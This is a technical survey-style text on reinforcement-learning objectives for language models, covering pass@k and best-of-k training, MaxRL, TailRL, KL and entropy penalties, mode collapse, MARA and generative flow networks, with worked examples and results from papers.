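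In a test with a known gradient, PKPO's error shrank steadily as the number of samples grew, with or without the leave-two-out baseline, but levelled off with the RLOO-style baseline. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the new baseline reduced an estimate of gradient variance by 77.4% by the end of training. Average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks was higher than with PKPO, by 2.4% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 5.2% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO remained competitive at very small k.

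Continuous rewards can matter more than the choice of estimator. Bagirov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO, rewarding it either for passing all of a problem's tests or for the fraction it passed. On the CodeContests benchmark, the all-or-nothing reward lowered pass@1 from 21.1% to 9.2% and pass@128 from 54.1% to 22.7%. The fractional reward raised pass@1 to 25.7% and lowered pass@128 slightly, to 51.6%. Training on best-of-k with fractional rewards improved best-of-k by up to 3.7 percentage points over the other methods they tried.

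### MaxRL: maximising the logarithm of success

Pass@k requires the designer to choose k in advance, and the right choice differs between problems and changes during training. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by maximising log p instead of p. Their method, MaxRL, applies to 0/1 rewards. The gradient is

∇ log p = (1/p) ∇p

so a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gets a weight of 100, and one that it solves half the time gets 2. The logarithm also has a series expansion in failure probabilities:

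log p = −[ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … ]

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail, or 1 − pass@k. Differentiating gives

∇ log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

MaxRL therefore trains on every k at once, with weight 1/k, while expected reward keeps only the k = 1 term. The result can be checked by multiplying each k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ by 1/k and adding the terms, which gives 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p.

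The estimator is simple. Ordinary policy gradients add up the gradients of the correct answers and divide by the number of samples, N. MaxRL divides by the number of correct answers instead. A group with no correct answer gives no update, so the weight cannot grow without limit. On average it is

(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ) / p

which never exceeds N. This matches the series cut off after N terms. More samples therefore bring the objective closer to log p, whereas in ordinary training they only reduce noise.

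MaxRL, the method of Tajwar and colleagues, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by that mean, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A single correct answer in eight then gets an advantage of 7, compared with 2.65 under GRPO, while a single failure in eight gets −1 instead of −2.65. MaxRL therefore avoids the extra weight that GRPO gives to problems the model has nearly mastered.

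The first comparison used a million computer-generated mazes, so training never repeated a problem. RLOO with 128 samples per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16. On a small fixed set of school mathematics problems, GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes over the data. MaxRL was slower but overtook them after about 30 passes and kept improving.

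When two Qwen3 models were trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on pass@1. Its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the untrained model's in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. It needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same pass@k, assuming a checker that always recognises a correct answer.

None of these experiments counted the different ways a model solved each problem. MaxRL treats all correct answers to a problem alike, so it can keep more problems solvable without keeping more ways to solve each one. The weight it gives a problem also doesn't fall toward zero as the success rate rises, unlike the weight under pass@k. At a success rate of 90%, the weight is 1.1, slightly more than under expected reward.

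### TailRL: a logarithm at every reward level

Many rewards are graded rather than right or wrong. If a designer counts every reward above a threshold as a success, training stops distinguishing among the answers that pass. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, on the task of drawing a box around an object in a photograph. The reward was the overlap with the correct box, from 0 to 1. When MaxRL counted any overlap above 0.5 as a success, only 2% of the final boxes had an overlap above 0.9. The paper's proposed method, TailRL, reached about 39%.

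TailRL treats every reward level as a separate pass mark. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward is the area under the curve that gives the probability of beating each threshold τ:

E[R] = ∫ P(R > τ) dτ

TailRL takes the logarithm of that probability first:

J = ∫ log P(R > τ) dτ

TailRL's gradient weights each reward threshold τ by 1/P(R > τ), so thresholds that the policy seldom exceeds get the most weight. With 0/1 rewards, all the thresholds describe the same event and TailRL reduces to MaxRL. In general, its gradient is the sum over k of the best-of-k gradients, each weighted by 1/k.

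For a group of samples, the rule splits the reward scale into slices and shares each slice equally among the samples that reach above it. Suppose that, out of 16 samples, one scores 0, fourteen score 0.5 and one scores 1. Fifteen samples share the lower half of the scale, which gives each of them 0.5/15 = 0.033. Only the best sample reaches the upper half, so it gets another 0.5, for a total of 0.533. Subtracting the group average of 0.0625 gives the advantages:

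| Sample | Expected reward | TailRL |
|---|---|---|
| The failure (reward 0) | −0.5 | −0.063 |
| Each fair answer (reward 0.5) | 0 | −0.029 |
| The success (reward 1) | +0.5 | +0.471 |

Training on expected reward pushes the failure down as hard as it pushes the success up, and does not push the fair answers either way. TailRL pushes the success up about 7.5 times as hard as it pushes the failure down. The fourteen fair answers together receive 87% of TailRL's downward push because there are so many of them.

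### Mazes and faster programs

To test TailRL on rare successes, Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a small transformer to solve mazes. A shortest path earned 1, and worse attempts earned partial credit for getting closer to the goal or for reaching it by a longer route. They started from seven versions of the model, whose rates of finding a shortest path ranged from 0.012% to 0.83%. From the weakest versions, TailRL learned reliably, but GRPO and RLOO did not. PKPO improved from every starting point but ended with a lower pass@1 than TailRL. From the stronger versions, GRPO, RLOO and TailRL all learned well.

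Starting from a success rate of 0.024%, TailRL barely improved with 4 samples per maze but learned with 16. Each training step used 256 mazes, so at the start, 16 samples per maze produced about one shortest path per step, and 4 produced about one every four steps. GRPO and RLOO improved little even with 256 samples per maze.

In a second experiment, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 rewrote slow C++ programs to make them faster. A rewrite that failed any test received a reward of 0. A correct one received a reward equal to its speedup, so copying the original program earned exactly 1. Before training, 74.4% of the answers were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster.

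Models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy. More than 98% of their programs passed every test, but their average reward settled just below 1. On new programs, the best of 1,024 attempts averaged a speedup of 0.98 for GRPO and 0.96 for RLOO, both worse than the untrained model. The model trained with TailRL failed more often, but its best of 1,024 attempts averaged a 7.7-fold speedup. Its average reward in training was 2.92, nearly three times the reward for copying. GRPO and RLOO therefore failed to maximise even expected reward, their own objective, since the model could have learned a policy that scored much higher on it.

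For example, suppose a group of 16 contains twelve copies and four real attempts at a rewrite, of which three fail and one runs three times as fast. The four attempts earn an average reward of 0.75, while a copy earns 1. When training subtracts the mean reward, the attempts' advantages add up to −0.75, so training discourages rewriting. Under TailRL they add up to +1.33, so rewriting becomes more common, and the model can improve at it until rewrites earn more than copies on average.

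The same push toward rewriting would be a mistake if practice could not raise the success rate. If at most one rewrite in four ever worked, and those that worked ran three times as fast, the agent would earn more reward on average by copying.

The model could also have reached high speedups without finding many kinds of optimisation. The TailRL rewrite that the paper prints runs 27 times as fast as the original but keeps the same algorithm. It mainly changes how the program reads and prints text and removes a step that clears a large table at the start. Repeating one such change could speed up many programs. The TailRL policy kept much higher entropy than the GRPO and RLOO policies, but it was still improving when training ended after one pass over the data.

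TailRL's advantage also appeared on a task closer to ordinary use, in which a model clicks on the right element in a screenshot. Its pass@1 was similar to RLOO's, but it matched RLOO's pass@1024 with 8 samples for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Each model was trained only once per method.

### How training on pass@k can lower pass@1

Improving pass@k can lower pass@1, and vice versa, even though the two have gradients in the same direction for every single problem. Barakat and colleagues attribute this to shared parameters, because an update that helps the model with one problem can hurt it on another. They call this negative prompt interference. It resembles ray interference, but here the choice of objective determines which problems improve at the expense of others.

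Suppose a model solves an easy problem 80% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time. A small update raises the hard problem's success rate by one percentage point but lowers the easy problem's by two, so average pass@1 falls by half a point. Pass@8 weights changes in success rate by 5.6 for the hard problem and 0.0001 for the easy one, so average pass@8 rises by about 2.8 points.

The proof generalises this example. Let w(x) be the pass@k weight of problem x, and let a(x) measure how well the gradient for that problem agrees with the average pass@1 gradient. Then

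∇J_k · ∇J₁ = E[ w(x) a(x) ]

where J_k and J₁ are average pass@k and average pass@1. Without the weights, the right-hand side could not be negative. With them it can be, if the problems with a low success rate are the ones that conflict with the rest. A small enough step along the pass@k gradient then raises pass@k and lowers pass@1. The result is conditional: if improving the hard problems also helps the easy ones, there is no conflict.

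In five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, 500 steps of pass@8 training raised pass@8 from 83.8% to 85.5% and lowered pass@1 from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine similarity between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients fell from +0.03, which is almost unrelated, to −0.25, which is a clear conflict. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, found a similar trade-off in supervised training, where a model learns from given answers. Training for 64 attempts raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6%, while pass@1 went from 15.8% to 13.5%, a drop not much larger than its standard error.

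The argument also applies to MaxRL, because 1/p favours hard problems too, but MaxRL gives easy problems more weight than pass@8 does. In the two-problem example, its weights are 20 for the hard problem and 1.25 for the easy one, so each point gained on the hard problem offsets a loss of up to 16 points on the easy one. For pass@8 the limit is more than 50,000, so the objective does almost nothing to prevent losses on the easy problem.

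### Problems the model never solves

Giving successes a large weight cannot help if the model never succeeds. Qu and colleagues, who studied mixing easy and hard problems, also trained a 4-billion-parameter model directly on pass@k, using problems it almost never solved. Pass@k training did not increase the share of problems the model could solve within eight attempts, and larger values of k gave consistently worse results than ordinary training.

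At a success rate of 0.01%, about 99.8% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer and so give no signal. A larger k also removes the signal from groups with many correct answers. With 16 samples and k = 8, nine correct answers guarantee that every subset of eight contains a correct answer, so the update is zero even though seven answers failed. According to Qu and colleagues, pass@k training mainly stops the model from concentrating further on problems it can already solve.

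TailRL's success in the mazes is consistent with this, because partial credit gave the policy a signal even when it missed the goal, and a skill learned in one maze carried over to others. Hard mathematics problems with 0/1 rewards can lack both advantages.

### The highest reward within an episode

Best-of-k takes the maximum reward over separate attempts, while max-reward reinforcement learning takes it over the steps of a single episode. The latter suits a program that alters a molecule step by step and keeps the best version. Four steps worth 3 each score higher than a single step worth 10 when rewards are summed as usual, but lower when only the maximum counts.

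To plan for the highest reward in an episode, an agent needs to remember the best reward so far. Suppose that reward is 5, and the next step gives 10 or 0 with equal probability. Taking the step raises the expected maximum to 7.5, but a rule that compares 5 with the average next reward, also 5, would show no benefit. Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, include the best reward so far in the information the agent uses to make decisions. Their agents did better than standard ones in two simulated goal-reaching environments. The objective still averages over episodes, so it does not favour an agent whose episodes differ from one another.

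### Why the best policy can still be deterministic

GX-Chen and colleagues pointed out that best-of-k with a single reward function always has a deterministic optimum, because no set of samples can score higher than those from a policy that always produces the same top-scoring outcome. The same holds for MaxRL, since log p is highest when p = 1, and for TailRL, since that policy is certain to exceed every threshold below the top score.

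What changes is how strongly training pushes towards this optimum. In the four-outcome example, a policy that produces D half the time already has a best-of-10 of 9.99, so giving up A and B entirely would gain less than 0.01. The table shows the push on D at three points, using the intermediate policies from the earlier account of ordinary training and assuming unlimited samples:

| Probability of D | Expected reward | Best-of-10 | TailRL |
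|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 8.9 |
| 0.50 | 2.28 | 0.04 | 4.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | less than 0.0000001 | 0.92 |

Best-of-10 speeds up D's rise at first, but its push then fades almost to nothing, which leaves A and B with a fair amount of the probability. This delays collapse, possibly for longer than anyone would train. TailRL's first push is much stronger and does not fade in the same way, so it goes on to remove A and B, much as exponential weighting does. With groups of 16 samples, TailRL's first push is about 1.25, still 14 times as strong as under expected reward.

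Best-of-k can favour a mixture of answers when the policy cannot distinguish which answer a problem needs. Suppose method X solves 60% of problems, method Y solves the other 40%, and the prompt does not reveal which method will work. Always using X gives a pass@1 and a pass@2 of 60%. Choosing X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time lowers pass@1 to 52% but raises pass@2 to 76%, the highest possible. Maximising log p leads to the same 60/40 split. If the model learns to distinguish the two kinds of problem, it does best by using one method for each, and the variety within each kind disappears. Randomised reward functions deliberately create uncertainty about which answer will be rewarded.

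## Entropy and KL penalties

The objectives described so far all reach their maximum when the policy always produces the same best outcome. With a penalty for low entropy, or for moving away from a reference policy, the best policy instead assigns some probability to every outcome, and a short formula gives the exact proportions.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

The reference policy, π_ref, is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from it:

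KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

It is zero when the two policies are identical. In the four-outcome example, with the starting policy as the reference, a policy that always produces D has a divergence of ln(1/0.01) = 4.6. The penalised objective subtracts τ times the divergence from the expected reward:

J_τ(π) = E[R(y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

At τ = 10, always producing D gets a reward of 10 but a KL penalty of 46, so it scores −36, below the starting policy's 1.0. At τ = 1, the penalty is 4.6, so it scores 5.4.

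To find the best policy, multiply each reference probability by exp(R/τ) and divide by the total, Z, so that the results sum to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/τ) / Z

Solving this for the reward gives R(y) = τ ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ ln Z. When this replaces R(y) in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

J_τ(π) = τ ln Z − τ KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only optimum, and training with a KL penalty amounts to matching a target distribution. The example has these targets:

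| τ | A | B | C | D | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.6% | 29.8% | 8.1% | 2.4% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 32.3% | 16.2% | 2.9% | 48.5% | 5.3 |
| 1 | 0.73% | 0.37% | 0.04% | 98.9% | 9.9 |

### The log-ratio rule

Dividing the formula for one outcome by the formula for another removes Z:

ln( π*(i) / π*(j) ) = ln( π_ref(i) / π_ref(j) ) + ( R(i) − R(j) ) / τ

A and B have the same reward, so the last term is zero and A stays twice as common as B at every τ. D starts out 60 times rarer than A, but its reward is 9 higher. They are equally common when 9/τ = ln 60, which gives τ = 2.2, and D is more common than A only when τ is below 2.2.

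Only the ratio of reward to τ appears in the rule, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the target as dividing τ by ten. A setting such as τ = 0.01 therefore means little without the units of reward. Raising only D's reward increases D's share without changing the ratio of A to C. With τ = 10 and a reward of 100, D's share is 99.5% and A is still 7 times as common as C. Lowering τ to 1 instead gives D a similar share but makes A 18 times as common as C.

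GRPO in effect changes the penalty coefficient τ for each prompt. It divides the rewards by their standard deviation σ within the group but doesn't rescale the penalty, which has the same effect as multiplying τ by σ. With 0/1 rewards, σ is 0.5 when half the answers are correct and about 0.1 when 99% are. The penalty is therefore relatively weak on problems that the model almost always solves.

Sinha and colleagues say that the KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse, and so needs careful tuning. This is true for outcomes with different rewards, but when outcomes have equal rewards, any penalty weight τ above zero gives a target distribution that keeps the original ratio of their probabilities.

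### The entropy bonus

An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference. If there are n possible outcomes and each has a reference probability of 1/n, the divergence is ln n minus the policy's entropy. Penalising the divergence therefore rewards entropy, and the optimal policy gives each outcome a probability proportional to exp(R/τ).

In the example, an entropy bonus with τ = 10 produces D 46% of the time, A and B 19% each, and C 17%. The bonus makes A and B equally common, which the KL penalty never does, but it also nearly doubles the share of the failure C.

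That side effect matters more when failures far outnumber successes. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token answers. If one of them earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the correct answer reaches a probability of 50% only when τ is below about 0.009. A pretrained reference model avoids this problem because it already gives nonsense almost no probability.

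Some trainers use both terms. With a KL penalty of strength τ and an entropy bonus of strength η, the optimum is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(τ/(τ+η)) · exp( R(y)/(τ+η) )

The entropy term flattens the reference distribution. With the entropy and KL strengths both at 1, A is 1.4 times as common as B instead of twice as common, and D has 86% of the probability.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpreted the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior, exp(R/τ) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of D against A are 1 to 60. At τ = 2, the evidence favours D by a factor of exp(4.5) ≈ 90, so the posterior odds are 1.5 to 1.

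They argued that plain reward maximisation would collapse a language model even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward function. They credited the KL penalty with keeping models fluent and varied. They also distinguished between choosing a target distribution that poorly describes what the designer wants and failing to reach the target in training.

### When the target itself is narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the target distribution itself often causes the collapse. They describe τ = 0.001 as a common setting. If two answers are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, the log-ratio rule then makes the better one exp(100) times as likely, or more than 10⁴³ times. Producing only the better answer is therefore the correct solution to the stated problem, and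 more data or a better optimiser would not restore the other.

They tested the rule on a policy with 100 possible outputs and two reward peaks. The higher peak gave a reward of 1.0 and the lower one 0.75, but the reference policy produced the lower one more often. The rule predicts that the two become equally common at τ = 0.132. In the experiment, the lower peak was still more common at τ = 0.15, and the higher peak was more common at τ = 0.10.

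The paper's second argument applies when all correct answers earn the same reward, as they do when the reward only checks correctness. If the reference model uses one correct method far more often than another, the target distribution does too, and lowering τ doesn't change the ratio between the two methods.

This second argument explains less than the first. With 0/1 rewards, the target has exactly the same mix of correct methods as the reference, and therefore the same effective number of modes. A model that was lopsided before training should stay equally lopsided. If it becomes more lopsided, as in the experiments by Yu and colleagues, something else must be the cause.

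### The direction of the divergence

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over the trained policy's own outputs. Researchers call it reverse KL. Forward KL, written KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's outputs instead, and many people expect it to preserve more variety. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its optimum, assuming that the reference can produce a best outcome:

π(y) = τ π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

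Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. The paper concludes that variety depends mainly on τ, the rewards and the reference, and much less on the direction of the divergence.

For equal rewards this is correct, since A is still twice as common as B. When rewards are unequal and τ is small, the two directions give very different results. At τ = 0.1, A's share in the four-outcome example is 0.67% under forward KL and about 5 × 10⁻³⁸ under reverse KL. Under forward KL, A's share shrinks roughly in proportion to τ rather than exponentially.

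In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute lost diversity to reverse KL. They found that forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric, each improved both pass@1 and pass@k. But changing the divergence does not always prevent collapse. Huang and colleagues saw accuracy crash in multiple runs, including one that used Jensen–Shannon divergence.

### MARA

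GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called MARA (Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation), which changes the rewards so that the target gives all good outcomes the same probability. For each batch of samples, it works as follows:

1. Choose a reward threshold above which an outcome counts as good.
2. Among the good samples, pick the one with the highest reference probability. This is the anchor, z.
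3. Replace the reward of every good sample y with R(z) + τ( ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y) ), and leave the other rewards unchanged.
4. Train with the new rewards and the usual KL penalty.

The added term is larger for outcomes that the reference rarely produces, and it exactly cancels their disadvantage. In the four-outcome example, the threshold is 1 and A is the anchor. At τ = 1, B's reward rises from 1 to 1.69, and the target gives A, B and D a probability of 32.7% each.

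However, D's reward falls from 10 to 5.09. MARA treats everything above the threshold as equally good, so the policy's mean reward, measured with the original rewards, is 3.9, compared with 9.9 under the plain KL penalty. Someone who cares mostly about D would need a threshold above 1, but then MARA would no longer protect A or B.

MARA also equalises probability across individual outputs rather than across methods, so a method that the model can word in a thousand ways would get a thousand times the probability of one with a single wording. Long answers tend to have low probabilities under the reference model, so they get larger bonuses.

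In the simplest test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had to produce 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either. Under the ordinary penalty, all but one run across several values of τ collapsed to a single answer. With MARA, many runs produced the two about equally often. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the untrained model already favoured. When two answers earn the same reward, the target never makes the initially less likely one the more common, so the target alone cannot explain any run that settled on 2.

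For open-ended chat, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one learned reward model and tested it with another:

| Training | Test reward | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

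The forward-KL version achieved the highest reward and produced the greatest number of distinct kinds of answer. The reverse-KL version produced more distinct kinds than GRPO, but the difference was smaller than the standard error of about 0.25. Neither version recovered the semantic diversity that the model lost in training.

The drug discovery experiments added MARA to REINVENT, an established program that trains a model to write molecules. The rewards combined predicted binding strength with ease of synthesis. Over five runs per setting, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules on average. These were mostly more molecules of the same kinds, since the number of structurally distinct groups did not increase overall and fell from 67 to 59 in one of the four comparisons.

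### Why a positive probability is not enough

An exponential is never zero, so the optimum gives a positive probability to every outcome that the reference can produce. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) prove this in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* and infer that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. They train one model to insert errors into mathematical reasoning and another to detect them, and they want the first model's errors to stay varied.

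The theorem is correct, but the inference fails for the small penalties that people use in practice, including theirs, where the KL penalty and entropy bonus both have a strength of 0.01. An error that fools the detector earns 1 more reward than an error that it catches. If the reference policy produces the two equally often, the optimal policy makes the undetected error exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹, times as likely as the detected one.

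Much milder settings can also effectively remove an outcome. In the four-outcome example with τ = 0.5, A's optimal probability is about one in a million, so training would almost never sample it.

Another problem is that the trainer estimates the penalty from the policy's own outputs. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image generators, notes that the penalty acts only on samples that the policy generates. If B has fallen from 30% to one in a million, the penalty adds τ ln(0.3/0.000001), or 12.6τ, to B's reward each time B is sampled. Halving B's probability again would add only about 0.7τ to this bonus, while also halving the chance of receiving it.

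Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, measured how often this happens in a small simulation. A policy chose among 300 responses, and two sets of these, each representing a correct method, earned a reward of 1. Even when the two methods began with equal probability, chance differences in sampling made their probabilities diverge, and usually more so with smaller groups of samples.

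They then ran 900 trials with KL penalties of 0.01 and 0.05, groups of 8 to 32 samples, and methods whose starting probabilities were sometimes unequal. The target would have kept the methods in their starting ratio. In 92.4% of the trials, one method fell below one expected sample per group within 1,000 updates. Only 2.6% of these methods rose back above that level within the next 200 updates, and the typical one fell almost to zero.

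Each response in the simulation had its own parameter, so recovery may be more common in a real network, where problems share parameters.

Their remedy stores varied correct answers from the untrained model and trains on them again, but only when the policy has become less likely to produce them than the untrained model was. The policy can then recover a lost way of solving a problem without having to sample it. Across six mathematics benchmarks, a half-billion-parameter model averaged 46.9% on pass@8 with this remedy and 45.4% with GRPO, while pass@1 was almost the same.

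### What the penalty selects when rewards are 0 or 1

When rewards are 0 or 1 and there is no penalty, infinitely many policies tie for best. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that a KL penalty selects one of them. As the penalty's weight τ approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and its correct answers kept in their original proportions. Of all fully correct policies, the filtered model is the closest to the reference in KL divergence.

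Dymetman also gives the value of τ needed for a chosen success rate μ when the reference model succeeds with probability p:

1/τ = ln( μ/(1 − μ) ) + ln( (1 − p)/p )

For a target of 90%, τ is 0.46 if the reference model is right half the time, 0.23 if it is right 10% of the time, and 0.06 if it is right only once in a million attempts. A setting of 0.001 is therefore much lower than a target of 90% requires.

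The filtered model preserves variety because it keeps every correct method, but a real policy may be unable to represent that model. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, and the first succeeds 90% of the time and the second 80%. A policy with full control over its output could drop the failures and use the methods in the ratio 90 to 80. If the policy can choose a method but cannot make either more reliable, the methods have average rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. At τ = 0.01, the log-ratio rule then makes the first method exp(10), or about 22,000, times as common as the second.

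Huang and colleagues describe training in this second way. They give each strategy a single reward and prove that nearly all the probability goes to the best strategy once the gap between the two highest rewards is large enough relative to τ. The same holds for Jensen–Shannon divergence. How well this describes a real model depends on whether training can make the weaker strategy more reliable.

Dymetman demonstrates the effect of a limited policy with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The reference model uses both earlier tokens to choose the last one and produces a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The trained policy chooses the last token using only the middle one, without access to the first.

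At τ = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. At τ = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would give about half its probability to the six correct sequences that contain different tokens.

Dymetman attributes this collapse to the policy's limits, but they explain only part of it. A policy with no memory of the first token can be fully correct on at most three sequences, one for each middle token, so it must lose most of its variety. But it could keep all three by choosing the first token at random and then copying it. This is always correct, as 000 is, and a suitable mixture of the three sequences is closer to the reference than 000 alone, so the mixture scores higher on the penalised objective at every τ above zero.

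The last step must come from the path that training took. Dymetman found the same kind of failure in a policy that could represent the filtered model exactly. The policy collapsed when training began at a very small τ, and much less when training began from a solution for a moderate τ. Gradually lowering τ may therefore preserve variety that starting with a small τ would destroy.

### Changing what the penalty measures

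Another option is to train the policy to match the filtered model directly. Reverse KL cannot be used for this because it is infinite for any policy that sometimes makes a mistake. Forward KL stays finite and penalises the policy for missing correct answers. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) uses a family of divergences that ranges between reverse and forward KL. Policies trained with divergences closer to forward KL kept more diversity.

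Covering the range of correct sequences can make a limited policy much less accurate. In Dymetman's example, the policy closest to the filtered model in forward KL covers the correct sequences well but is right only 39% of the time. That may suit someone who can check many samples and keep the good ones, but not someone who needs a single reliable answer.

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) applies the KL penalty only to the distribution over correct answers. Unlike the ordinary penalty, this version does not discourage the policy from moving probability away from wrong answers. On mathematics problems, it allowed higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength while preserving the variety of correct answers.

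*SAGE* keeps the KL penalty but changes the reference to favour less common lines of reasoning at points where the model is uncertain how to continue. This addresses the bias that every ordinary KL penalty inherits from its reference, since a rare correct method can become more common relative to the others only if the reference or the reward favours it.

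## Sampling outcomes in proportion to their reward

A KL penalty keeps two equally good outcomes as unequal as they were in the reference policy. Another approach drops the reference and gives the policy a different target, in which the probability of each outcome is proportional to its reward raised to a power α:

π(y) = R(y)^α / Σ R(z)^α

The reward exponent α sets how strongly the target favours high rewards. The four-outcome example has these targets:

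| α | A | B | C | D | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 19% | 0 | 61% | 6.5 |
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0 | 83% | 8.5 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0 | 98% | 9.8 |

The target policy produces A and B equally often, although A started out twice as common, because the starting probabilities do not appear in the formula. C earns nothing, so the policy never produces it.

Multiplying every reward by the same number leaves the target unchanged, so α, unlike β and τ, does not depend on the units of reward. The rewards do need a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to all of them changes the target. If every reward rose by 1, D's share at α = 1 would fall to 69% and C's would rise to 6%. With 0/1 rewards, the exponent has no effect and the target gives all correct outcomes equal probability.

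### Generative flow networks

Computing the target directly would require summing over every possible outcome, which is infeasible for objects such as molecules. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, to learn the target without that sum. GFlowNets apply to objects that a policy builds step by step, for example by joining chemical fragments.

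The method treats the building process as a network of pipes. Each partly built object is a junction, and each possible action is a pipe to the next junction. Water enters at the empty object and leaves at the finished ones. Two conditions fix the flow:

- At every unfinished object, the flow in equals the flow out.
- At every finished object, the flow in equals the reward (or the reward raised to α).

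The policy then chooses each action with a probability equal to that pipe's share of the flow leaving the junction.

Suppose the first action in the four-outcome example leads to junction M or junction N. M can lead to A or B, and N can lead to A or D. With α = 1, the rewards add up to 12, so 12 units of water must enter the network. If half of A's unit arrives through each junction, M carries 1.5 units and N carries 10.5. The policy goes to N with probability 10.5/12 and from there to D with probability 10/10.5, so it reaches D with probability 10/12, or 83%. It reaches A with a total probability of 1/12 over the two routes, the same as B.

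The general proof works forward from the start. If the policy reaches each earlier junction with probability equal to that junction's share of the total flow, then it reaches the next junction with probability equal to its share too. Repeating this step shows that the same holds for every finished object.

A method that treated each route as a separate outcome would make A twice as common as B here, because A has two routes. Bengio and colleagues show that this error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so that the method samples large molecules far more often than small ones only because they can be assembled in more orders.

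### The trajectory balance loss

A neural network has to learn the flows from samples. The first GFlowNets compared the flow in and out at each junction, and information about the reward travelled slowly back along long sequences of actions. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, replaced this with a loss on the whole path from the empty object s₀ to the finished object sₙ = x:

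L = ( ln [ Z · Π P_F(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) / ( R(x) · Π P_B(sₜ₋₁ | sₜ) ) ] )²

Both products run over the steps of the path. P_F is the policy being trained. P_B gives the probability that a partly built object came from each of its possible predecessors. Z is a trainable number that estimates the total flow. If the loss is zero on every path, the policy samples finished objects exactly in proportion to their reward.

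Text that a model writes from left to right has only one path to each answer, so P_B is always 1 and the loss becomes

L = ( ln Z + ln π(y) − ln R(y) )²

In the four-outcome example with Z = 12, the starting policy gives D a log-ratio of ln(12 × 0.01 / 10) = −4.4, so training raises its probability. A's log-ratio is ln(12 × 0.6 / 1) = +2.0, so training lowers its probability. C has no finite loss because its reward is zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. In practice, designers avoid this by giving failures a small positive reward. A reward of 0.001 would leave C with a probability below 0.01%.

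This loss has the same minimum whichever policy generated the paths, as long as the paths cover all the outcomes. The trainer can therefore add random actions or reuse stored examples of D without changing the target.

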